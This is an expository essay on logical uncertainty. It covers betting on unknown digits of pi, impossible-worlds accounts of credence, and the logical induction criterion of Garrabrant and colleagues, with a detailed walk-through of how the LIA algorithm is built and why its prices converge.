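Mathematicians may call a conjecture probably true because they have checked many cases, related results support it, or nobody has found a counterexample despite years of trying. On the loose-talk view, they are only reporting this evidence and effort, and their statement implies no number that would have to obey the laws of probability. When Garrabrant and colleagues mention conjectures for which there is "quite a bit of evidence", a defender of this view can agree with them and still deny that it makes sense to ask exactly how much.

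This view is quite plausible for famous conjectures, since it would be odd to argue about whether Goldbach's conjecture deserves a credence of 0.97 or 0.98. The view is less helpful to the bettor, who has no evidence for any particular digit and has not tried to find one. If she takes it literally, she may conclude that no probability applies to her ticket and that she should refuse all such bets.

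But suppose the bookmaker offers her ten tickets, one for each possible digit, at 5 cents each. The set costs 50 cents, and exactly one ticket will pay $1. She doesn't need a view about probability to see that she should buy the set. Now the bookmaker withdraws the ticket for 3. The other nine cost 45 cents and will pay $1 unless the digit is 3. It would be strange to refuse this offer on the grounds that mathematics has no probabilities. The bookmaker can go on withdrawing tickets until only the 7 is left. At some point she may want to stop buying, but then she needs a reason to stop there.

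A defender of the loose-talk view can point out that about one in ten of the digits of pi computed so far is a 7, so a policy of paying 5 cents for tickets like this one would have made money, and a policy of paying 98 cents would have been ruinous. On this version of the view, 0.1 describes the record of a policy, not the probability that this particular digit is a 7. Unlike the other proposals, this version both supports sensible betting and explains why 0.1 seems better than 0.99.

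Relying on the record of similar cases works so well for the digits of pi because they form a long series of such cases with no obvious pattern. The twin prime conjecture doesn't belong to any such series. Even a simpler claim, such as that a particular large odd number is prime, usually belongs to several series with different records. So a bettor who stops talking about probabilities still has to decide which record to rely on, as she would if she followed Savage's rule.

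### Keeping the question and adding impossible worlds

The logician Jaakko Hintikka argued that if someone hasn't noticed that a situation is impossible, we can include it among the possibilities she takes seriously. This allows for a reasoner who is unsure of a theorem, but it doesn't remove the question about credences.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops a version based on Hacking's work. He describes a first-year student using a four-row truth table to check Peirce's law, a formula of elementary logic. She grows more confident as each row comes out true, and it seems wrong to call her irrational for having been unsure at the start. Pettigrew therefore judges people by their "personally possible" worlds, the ones they haven't yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other means. A choice is irrational only if some alternative would have been better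 in every such world.

In his main example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is equivalent to "A or B". As far as she can tell, all eight combinations of true and false are possible, and any credences are acceptable, even a lower one in C than in A. Once she notices the connection, only four combinations remain. If her credences in A and B are 0.3 and 0.4, her credence in C must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. If she then learns that A and B can't both be true, it must be 0.7.

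The bettor has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit, although nine of them are impossible. If she pays 10 cents for the ticket, the bookmaker no longer has a guaranteed profit by this standard, because she wins in one of the ten. Pettigrew uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to show that credences are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they result from giving each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights give 0.1 for every digit. But she may also give 0.991 to the world where the digit is a 7, so the lopsided credences that satisfied Dogramaci's rules are safe too.

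Dogramaci suspects that rules of this kind don't forbid anything. He was criticising a similar proposal by Robbie Williams, which replaces logical possibility with whatever might be true as far as a given person is concerned. A student could follow Descartes's argument, be certain that he is thinking, and still excuse his doubts by saying that, for him, he might not exist. Pettigrew answers that ruling out a possibility and setting a credence are separate processes, and the second can fail when the first succeeds. If the bettor worked out that the digit was a 4 but, through some lapse, kept her credence of 0.1 in a 7, she would break his rule. That answer seems right, but it only covers what happens after the calculation.

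Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe anybody's state of mind. He finds none of the candidates plausible as a description of what he was picturing when he blundered into checkmate, including a position in which his opponent's bishop couldn't move. Even if he is wrong, the bettor doesn't yet know how to divide her credence among the ten worlds.

She may also have to decide whether to do the calculation at all. Pettigrew proposes using I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to determine when people deserve criticism for not knowing a logical fact. Roughly, finding something out is worthwhile if the expected improvement in one's decisions outweighs the resources used. If calculation used no resources, there would be no reason to leave any undone, and Pettigrew accepts that logical omniscience is still required of an agent with unlimited computing power and storage.

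Calculation does have a cost for the bettor. Suppose the ticket is on sale for 5 cents, and a friend with a computer offers to find the digit first for 3 cents. With a credence of 0.1, the bettor would buy the ticket even without help, expecting to gain 5 cents on average. With help, she would buy only if the digit was a 7, so her expected gain would be 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 cents. The help is worth the difference, 4.5 cents, so she should accept it. With a credence of 0.99, she would already be almost sure of winning, and the help would be worth only a twentieth of a cent. Even if she agrees that an ideal reasoner would know the digit, or that her uncertainty is really about a sentence, she needs a credence to decide whether to pay the 3 cents.

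## What does the logical induction criterion require?

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to meet only two of the seventeen requirements directly. A computer must be able to produce the credences, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. "In practice" is hard to define exactly. In their set-up, a reasoner publishes a price for every sentence each day, traders buy and sell at those prices, and proofs slowly come in. The reasoner fails if some trader with limited computing time can make unlimited winnings while risking only a limited amount.

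### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

The proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. On day 1,000, the reasoner knows every theorem with a proof of at most 1,000 characters and has to guess about everything else.

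A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, which serves as the reasoner's credence. A share in a sentence works like the $1 tickets in the earlier examples. Anyone who sells a share she doesn't own owes whatever that share pays out.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a huge spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column a day. They make her write everything down to separate what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people see at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the sum is long. The reasoner isn't treated as knowing the answer until she has counted the ones and put a 1 in the cell.

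Prices in a market don't have to be sensible. A market can price a sentence and its negation at 90 cents each, every day forever, so the criterion has to be what rules this out.

Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value a trader's shares before anyone has settled the sentences. A world marks every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not" and "if... then") and marks everything on that day's list true. Before the deductive process has released any theorems about pi, the 87,653rd digit can be both a 3 and a 7 in a plausible world, because it takes some arithmetic to exclude that, but it can't both be a 7 and not be a 7. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible. In the cases that interest Garrabrant and colleagues, the worlds that always remain plausible are exactly those consistent with the whole theory.

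The list of theorems determines which worlds are plausible, whereas Pettigrew's personally possible worlds depend on what a particular person has noticed. A reasoner therefore can't excuse a bad price for ever by failing to notice a theorem.

### Traders

A trader is a sequence of daily trading strategies. Suppose that on day 7 a share in A costs 40 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents. A trader that buys three shares in A for $1.20 and sells two in B for 60 cents has 60 cents less in cash. Garrabrant and colleagues write this trade as −0.6 + 3A − 2B. Every trade is worth exactly zero at that day's prices. A trader can profit only if its holdings are worth more in the plausible worlds than they were at market prices.

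"Logical Induction" gives the example of a trader that knows some arithmetic and thinks the market is too confident in Goldbach's conjecture. The trader buys four shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents each, sells three in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents each and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The net cost is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the trader gains $1.53. If the conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and still gains 53 cents.

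A trader can also make money without knowing what a sentence means. A and "not not A" have the same truth value in every plausible world, so they should cost the same. Suppose A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50. One trader in the paper buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price gap. Here it buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps the extra cent.

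### Exploitation

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. By the end of day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 and could still lose all of it, because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. From day 100 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader now holds 100 shares that cost $50, so it is $50 ahead. It gains another 50 cents each day at the expense of the reasoner, who has to trade at her own prices.

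To turn this into a definition, Garrabrant and colleagues add up everything the trader holds on day n, including cash and debts, and value the total in each world that is plausible on that day. They do this for every day and put all the values into one set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade made on day i at the market's prices, and W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. In the example, the values never fall below −$49.50 and eventually exceed any amount.

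A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Any such market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n³. A bound of n³ allows a million steps on day 100, whereas 2ⁿ, which is not a polynomial, would allow about 10³⁰.

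The criterion counts what a trader's shares are worth in each plausible world, because counting only the money that the reasoner has paid out on proven sentences would miss some bad prices. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents. Once the deductive process has released "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. Yet the reasoner will never pay out on them, because neither A nor B will ever be proven. One such purchase doesn't exploit the market, because the gain is limited. But if the prices stay the same and the trader buys the same shares every day, its gains have no limit.

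A trader can exploit the reasoner without being certain to win anything. Suppose nobody ever proves or refutes some sentence, and its price is 50 cents on the first day and halves every day after that. A trader that buys one share a day will never spend more than $1 in total. After 1,000 days it holds 1,000 shares. It is at least $999 ahead in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, and less than $1 behind in the others. This counts as exploitation, although the trader may never collect a cent. That seems fair, even though one could object that winnings nobody can verify are worthless, because the reasoner kept lowering the sentence's price without ever having a proof that it was false.

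### Limits on time and risk

The classical bookmaker needs just one logical fact, but a trader can earn only a limited amount from one fact. The trader that keeps buying "1+1=2", for example, has its fact built in from the start, but it stops profiting once the reasoner corrects the price. To keep winning against a reasoner that learns, a trader needs a continuing supply of new facts.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result in 2016, gives a good example of facts that are hard to compute. The Ackermann function grows so fast that Ackermann(4,4) already has too many digits for anyone to write down. Let the sentence for day n be "the digit of pi at position Ackermann(n,n) is a 7." Somebody who knew all these digits could make money every day from a reasoner who charged 10 cents a share. But if the digits are as hard to predict as they look, no polynomial-time trader can find them quickly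 enough, so a bookmaker's knowledge of them no longer counts against the reasoner.

At a price of 99 cents, by contrast, a trader could sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle the bet, and then sell another. It collects 99 cents each time, and if about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it owes $1 only about one time in ten. It doesn't need to know any of the digits in advance. The criterion therefore distinguishes 0.1 from 0.99 here, which Dogramaci's and Pettigrew's rules could not do.

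The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that questions about logical uncertainty can't be answered without considering how hard computations are, and Garrabrant and colleagues say his arguments partly inspired their work. They chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would give a reasoner that misses more patterns but needs less computation.

The lower bound on losses is needed because a trader with unlimited credit can beat good prices. Suppose that a new sentence appears each day, that half of these sentences are true in no discernible pattern, and that a share in each costs 50 cents. A trader buys one share and doubles its order after every loss. If the first sentence is false, it loses 50 cents. It then buys two shares for $1, and if the second sentence is true, it gains $1 and is 50 cents ahead overall. It can start again after every win, so its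 winnings have no limit. But ten false sentences in a row would cost it $511.50, and if the runs of false sentences get longer without limit, as runs of tails do with a fair coin, so do its losses. Without the lower bound, this trader would count as exploiting the market, even though the prices are as good as they could be expected to be.

Even a trader that has found a real flaw can fail to exploit it by betting too much. In one of the paper's examples, the price of a sentence keeps swinging, and a trader buys 10 shares when the price is low, sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. If the low price is 40 cents and the high price is 60, the trader makes $2, then $20, then $200. But it has to put up $4, then $40, then $400, and in a world where the sentence is false, the shares it is holding are worthless. Its worst plausible position is −$4 in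 the first round, −$38 in the second and −$378 in the third, and it keeps falling without bound. A more cautious trader that never holds more than one share does exploit the market, because it makes 20 cents on every swing and never risks more than 40.

### Sentences about their own prices

A market is a computable sequence, so a theory that can describe any computation, such as Peano arithmetic, can describe the market. One can then use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

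Suppose a trader buys one share in this sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the reasoner sets the price at 49 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid 49 cents for something worth $1. If she sets it at 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every price. There is a new sentence of this kind each day, so if the criterion covered traders like this one, no market could satisfy it.

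Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can change the order only slightly. A strategy is a formula built from past and present prices and fixed fractions, using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero.

A continuous trader can still come close to the forbidden strategy. For example, it can buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share at any price from 51 cents, and shift steadily from one to the other in between. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share, and at 50 cents it does nothing. If the price is 49.9 cents, the sentence is true, but the trader buys only a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At 49.99 cents it gains about half a cent. The reasoner can make this gain arbitrarily small by moving the price closer to 50 cents. If a continuous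 trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The proof that logical inductors exist depends on finding such prices for every sentence at once.

One can read the rule as a limit on how precisely traders see prices. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a reasoner needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about her own prices, though they mention other ways to achieve it. For example, instead of seeing the price, a trader could receive a random verdict of "true" or "false" on each sentence, with the price as the probability of "true".

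Continuity would not stop a trader with unlimited time from exploiting the market. Such a trader could run the market's own program, find out today's price before placing its order, and then write "buy one share" or "sell one share". Either order is continuous because it doesn't mention the price. By waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, the trader could win at least 50 cents on every bet, for ever. Every computable market has a computable trader of this kind. So besides excusing the reasoner from knowing what a better-informed bookmaker knows, the time limit makes it possible for a program to meet the criterion. Even with the limit, the reasoner needs to be able to compute for longer than the traders do.

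### What changed from the classical Dutch book condition

| | Classical condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bet | Anyone, including a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics | Traders whose strategies a program can write out in polynomial time |
| How bets may depend on prices | In any way | Continuously |
| Which worlds matter | Those consistent with every logical consequence of the theory | Those consistent, as far as the connectives go, with the theorems released by that day |
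| What counts as failure | A set of bets that loses the reasoner money in every world | Possible winnings for a trader that grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited |
| Smallest loss that matters | Any amount, however small | No finite amount is enough |

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe their criterion as a weakening of the "no Dutch book" condition that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to support probability theory. It is weaker because it removes most of the bettors' advantages and tolerates small mistakes. For example, a logical inductor can have credences of 0.51 in both a sentence and its negation for a million days, as long as it doesn't keep them forever.

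In one respect, though, the new condition is stricter than de Finetti's test, which faults a reasoner only for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the reasoner money in every world. If the price of a sentence halves each day and nobody ever proves or disproves it, a trader who buys a share every day loses a little in some worlds and gains a great deal in others. Garrabrant and colleagues count this against the reasoner even though it isn't a Dutch book.

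A market that forever prices both a sentence and its negation at 90 cents fails the logical induction criterion. A trader that sells one share of each every day collects $1.80 and owes exactly $1 in every plausible world, so it gains 80 cents a day without risk.

The criterion gives much less help to a bettor who has one minute to decide about the 87,653rd digit of pi, because it applies to the entire infinite sequence of price lists, and a single ticket can cost the reasoner at most $1. She can charge 99 cents for a ticket on 7 today, for no reason, and still be a logical inductor if she corrects the price later.

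## How is a logical inductor constructed?

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm called LIA that satisfies the logical induction criterion. Given any deductive process, LIA computes a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Before this construction, the criterion might have been impossible to satisfy, since it sets one reasoner against infinitely many traders. Other criteria that look reasonable can't be satisfied together. For example, no reasoner can be computable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive.

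LIA has three parts. MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing. Budgeter limits a trader's losses. TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, so that MarketMaker only has to set prices against a single trader.

### MarketMaker

On day n, MarketMaker takes a trading strategy for that day and the prices from all earlier days. It returns a finite list of prices at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on day 1 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

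The strategy is a formula that gives an order for any set of prices, so MarketMaker can work out what the trader would do before it settles on a price. The argument that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting them:

new price of A = max(0, min(1, old price of A + shares of A bought at the old prices))

Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. The rule raises a price if the strategy would buy and lowers it if the strategy would sell, and the max and min keep the price between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but only the direction of the change matters.

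Suppose the strategy trades on a single sentence and buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p. At 50 cents it buys a tenth of a share, so the rule raises the price to 60 cents. At 90 cents it sells three tenths of a share, and the rule lowers the price to 60 cents. At 60 cents it makes no trade, so the rule leaves the price unchanged, which makes 60 cents a fixed point of the rule.

A strategy that buys one share at any price has a different sort of fixed point. Starting from 30 cents, the rule gives $1.30, which the cut-off reduces to $1. At $1 the strategy still buys its share, but the price can't go any higher. The trader has paid $1 for the share, so it breaks even if the sentence is true and loses $1 if it is false. A strategy that always sells pushes the price down to $0 and gets nothing for its shares.

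At a fixed point, the strategy buys shares in a sentence only if the price is $1, because otherwise the rule would raise the price. It sells only if the price is $0, because otherwise the rule would lower it. So the strategy can't make a profit in any world, even one where a sentence and its negation are both true.

With one sentence, a fixed point always exists. The rule can't lower a price of $0 or raise a price of $1, and if the strategy is continuous, the rule can't switch from raising prices to lowering them without leaving some price in between unchanged. Most strategies involve several sentences, and the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous rule for moving points around inside a square, a cube or their equivalent in any finite number of dimensions leaves at least one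 point where it was. The theorem applies because the prices of two sentences are a point in a square, the prices of three are a point in a cube, and each strategy mentions only finitely many sentences.

Strategies have to be continuous because otherwise the rule might have no fixed point. For example, the forbidden trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, so the rule sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, leaving no price unchanged.

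Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to it. A strategy that buys 3 × (0.6 − p) shares also has its fixed point at 60 cents. But if we start at 50 cents, the rule gives 80 cents, then 20 cents, and then alternates between $1 and $0 forever. Prices in a market also have to be fractions, and the fixed point may not be one. For a strategy that buys 0.5 − p² shares, the fixed point is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7071.

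MarketMaker therefore goes through all the finite lists of fractional prices and stops at the first one that passes a test. It works out the strategy's order at those prices, then values it under every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. The list passes on day n if the gain is never more than 2⁻ⁿ. Because the strategy is continuous, any prices close enough to the fixed point will pass, so the search always ends. For the 0.5 − p² strategy, 70 cents passes on day 5, since the trader buys a hundredth of a share and gains at most 0.3 cents, and the limit is about 3 cents. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 cents, so 70 cents fails, but 70.7 cents passes.

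The test limits the gain on the whole order. Fletcher (2017) describes this slightly differently in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, where the trader pays more than 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars for any share it buys and gets less than 2⁻ⁿ dollars for any share it sells. The paper doesn't prove this, and the last example is an exception, because the trader buys a small amount on day 5 at only 70 cents.

If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, the trader's total gain by day n is at most

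1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars.

The total never reaches $1, so the trader doesn't exploit the market. This holds for every deductive process, because MarketMaker doesn't use the list of theorems. It also holds however long the trader takes to compute its strategies, as long as MarketMaker receives each day's strategy before setting that day's prices.

### Budgeter

The criterion covers infinitely many traders. Giving MarketMaker the sum of all their orders can fail, because one trader's losses can cancel another's gains. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, their combined gain is zero, so the prices pass MarketMaker's test every day even though the first trader exploits the market. Budgeter prevents this by stopping the losing trader.

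Budgeter takes in a budget of b dollars, a trader's strategies up to today, the past prices and the deductive process. It gives out a new strategy for today. It starts by valuing the trader's holdings on each earlier day in every world that was plausible on that day. If the trader was ever b dollars or more behind in one of them, the new strategy is to do nothing, today and on every later day. Otherwise, Budgeter multiplies today's order by

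the smallest value, over today's plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, loss on today's order / money left).

The money left in a world is the budget plus the value of the trader's past trades there. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is $3 behind in the worst plausible world, so it has $2 left. If today's order would lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. If it would lose only $1.50 there, and no more than the money left in any other plausible world, Budgeter leaves the order unchanged.

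The loss on an order depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not set yet, so the scaling factor is also a formula in those prices. This formula uses only the operations that trading strategies allow, so the new strategy is still continuous.

Budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses never reach its budget of b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget it makes the same trades and still exploits the market.

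The rule can exclude a trader for being right too early. A trader that spends $3 on shares in an unproven sentence is $3 behind in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. If its budget is $3, it can never trade again, even if the deductive process releases the sentence the following week, whereas a budget of $4 would let it continue.

Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the list of theorems. The price of a proven sentence rises without any rule setting it to $1, because traders that keep selling the sentence use up their budgets, while traders that buy it can no longer lose money on it in any plausible world.

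### TradingFirm

TradingFirm takes past prices and outputs one strategy that combines the traders. It needs a list of every efficiently computable trader, but no program can always determine which other programs run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time and produces a valid strategy, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trades that day.

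Every pair on the list is an efficiently computable trader, because a polynomial limits its running time. The list includes each such trader at least once, because some polynomial gives its program enough time. The program that runs LIA to compute today's price is also on the list, but no polynomial gives it enough steps to keep doing so.

The kth trader on the list starts on day k, so TradingFirm never has to run more than n traders on day n. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and adds up their orders with these weights:

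combined order = sum over all k up to n and all b of 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b)

The first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4. Its $2 copy and the second trader's $1 copy each have a weight of 1/8, and all the weights add up to 1. Although each trader has infinitely many copies, TradingFirm can calculate the weighted sum of their orders in a finite time. If it calculates that trader k can't have lost as much as $10 by today, then every copy with a budget above $10 places the same order, so TradingFirm can treat them all as one copy with a weight of 2^(−k−10).

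With these weights, losing copies can't cancel out a winning trader's unlimited gains. A copy with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b dollars, and TradingFirm multiplies that loss by the copy's weight. If every copy lost its whole budget, each trader's copies would together lose that trader's share of the weight times 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2 dollars. The shares add up to 1, so TradingFirm can never lose more than $2 in a plausible world.

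Suppose that the tenth trader exploits the market and never falls $5 behind. Starting late changes its holdings by only a limited amount, so assume that a $5 budget is still enough. The $5 copy has weight 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768. When that copy is $1 million ahead in some plausible world, it adds about $30.50 to TradingFirm's holdings there, and all the other copies together can subtract at most $2. If the copy's gains grow without limit, so do TradingFirm's. So TradingFirm exploits the market whenever any trader on the list does.

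### Putting the parts together

Each day, LIA gives the past prices to TradingFirm, passes the combined strategy to MarketMaker, and publishes the prices that MarketMaker finds:

prices on day n = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(earlier prices), earlier prices)

If some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, so no such trader exists, and LIA is a logical inductor. This proves the existence theorem, which states that for every deductive process, there is a computable market that satisfies the logical induction criterion. A logical inductor therefore exists for any theory whose axioms a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic or the usual axioms of set theory.

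A market with only two traders shows how the prices improve. Each day brings a new sentence, and the deductive process releases it the next day, so all the sentences are true. At a price of p, the first trader buys 0.8 − p shares and the second buys 0.4 − p. If they start with equal weights, MarketMaker sets the price at 60 cents, where the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The second trader loses 8 cents on each sentence. Once it has lost $1, its $1 copy stops trading. That copy had half of the trader's weight, so the price rises to about 67 cents. After it has lost $2, only a quarter of its weight is left, and the price rises to 72 cents. Each further dollar it loses halves the remaining weight, and the price approaches the 80 cents the first trader is willing to pay. The full list includes traders willing to pay more, who push the price closer to $1.

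Prices can also combine information from several traders. Let a be the price of A and b the price of "not A". One trader buys 0.6 − a shares in A. Another buys 1 − a − b shares in each sentence, because exactly one of them will pay $1. If the second trader were alone, any two prices that added up to $1 would be a fixed point. With both traders in the market and equal weights, the only fixed point is 60 cents for A and 40 cents for "not A", although neither trader alone would determine the price of "not A".

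LIA's early prices can be absurd. Any sentence that the combined strategy doesn't mention on a given day costs $0, and only one trader is active on the first day, so Goldbach's conjecture, its negation and "1+1=2" may all cost nothing. Even much later, a trader may win a lot of money before the prices stop it. TradingFirm gains less than $1 in total, and the other copies lose at most $2, so the tenth trader's $5 copy can contribute no more than $3. But that copy's weight is 1/32,768, so the proof only limits its winnings before weighting to about $98,000.

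### Running cost

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the proofs clear rather than the algorithm fast. They don't give a running time for LIA, because it depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the fractions. For example, if one of the first ten pairs were a program that never stops and the polynomial n¹⁰⁰⁰, TradingFirm would spend 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on that pair alone on day 10.

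MarketMaker's search is slow too. If a strategy mentions 100 sentences, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to price them in whole cents, and the search also includes fractions of a cent. Budgeter may have to check about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false for the same sentences to find out which are plausible. A logical inductor could presumably do less work each day if its prices were allowed to settle more slowly, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how large that trade-off is. They also prove that no program can calculate in advance, for every theorem, how long its price will take to get close to $1.

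The construction hardly depends on polynomial time, so one could use traders that need less computation. It needs a list of traders, a way to run each trader that is guaranteed to finish, and continuous strategies. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, says in slides for a talk on the result that Brouwer's theorem lets an algorithm meet "a fairly arbitrary set" of conditions of this type.

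*Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that resisting more powerful traders doesn't require a new algorithm. An ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit, relative to the theorems released by those same days. The reasoner has to wait much longer for each new price list, but by the nth one an ordinary trader has had more time than an exponential-time trader would get on day n.

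### Comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend LIA for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor treats every program as a hypothesis about the sequence, gives simpler programs more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It is uncomputable, partly because some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no general method can identify all of them.

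LIA also uses an endless list of programs, weights some more heavily than others, and reduces the weight of those that do badly. But it gives each program a time limit, adds only one trader a day, and needs only approximate prices. A computer with enough time and memory could therefore compute its prices for any day.

Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict the sequence, while a trader only has to find an error in prices that already reflect the other traders' information. For example, the trader that made the prices of A and "not A" add up to $1 improved both prices without determining which sentence was true.

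LIA doesn't use the meanings of sentences either. If we number the basic sentences of arithmetic, the deductive process sends LIA only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". The numbered items don't have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using some of them for the bits of a webcam image, so that one market would learn about both mathematics and what the camera sees.

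They also prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor predicts bit sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor. The proof adds a new symbol to the language for each bit of an unknown sequence, and none of these symbols appear in the theory's axioms. For every finite string of bits, the inductor's limiting credence is greater than the same fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns. No fixed fraction works in the other direction, so the inductor is strictly better in this sense. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the limiting credences are uncomputable, and LIA computes only each day's approximation to them.

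Solomonoff's predictor has been useful in theory even though nobody can run it, and combining the advice of many weighted experts is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a few fast traders, then finding nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. In 2016 they wrote that nobody had yet tested whether this would work.

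## Which expectations about mathematical belief does the criterion meet?

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion for computability and resistance to Dutch books, then proved that ten more of their seventeen requirements follow from it. The proofs don't depend on how LIA sets its prices, so they apply to every logical inductor. Most of them show that if a market lacked the required property, an efficiently computable trader could profit from this forever while risking only a limited amount, so the market wouldn't be a logical inductor.

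### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If one didn't, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price fell below the first and rose above the second infinitely many times. A trader could exploit this by buying below 40 cents and selling above 60. Strategies have to be continuous, so the trader's orders must change gradually with the price instead of jumping from nothing to a whole share.

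Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that buys and sells gradually and always holds between zero and one share. When the price drops below 45 cents, it buys a fraction of the amount it needs to reach one full share. That fraction grows as the price falls, and at 40 cents or below it buys all the rest. It sells in the same way, starting above 55 cents and selling everything at 60. For example, if it has no shares and the price is 42 cents, it buys 0.6 of a share. If the price is 39 cents the next day, it buys the other 0.4.

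We can work out its profit by comparing each trade with one at 50 cents. The trader never pays more than 45 cents a share or accepts less than 55, so it does at least 5 cents better on every share it buys or sells. Its cash on any day is therefore at least

5 cents × (shares bought and sold so far) − 50 cents × (shares held now).

The trader never holds more than one share, so it is never more than 50 cents behind, even in a world where the sentence is false. Each time the price goes from one level to the other and back, the trader buys one share and sells one, and earns at least 10 cents. After five round trips it can't be behind at all, and its winnings grow without limit if the price keeps moving back and forth.

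The trader also has to be efficiently computable. Its order on day n depends on its holdings, and therefore on all its earlier orders, but the formula repeats the same few lines for each past day, so a program can write it out in polynomial time. So the trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor's prices can't swing like this forever. Nobody needs to know in advance that 40 and 60 cents are the right levels, because the criterion covers a trader for every pair of levels.

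The limiting prices are coherent because similar traders would exploit the market if they weren't. The trader that kept buying "1+1=2" at 50 cents would also exploit the market if a theorem's price settled at any other value below $1. If a refuted sentence's price stayed above zero, a trader could exploit the market by selling it.

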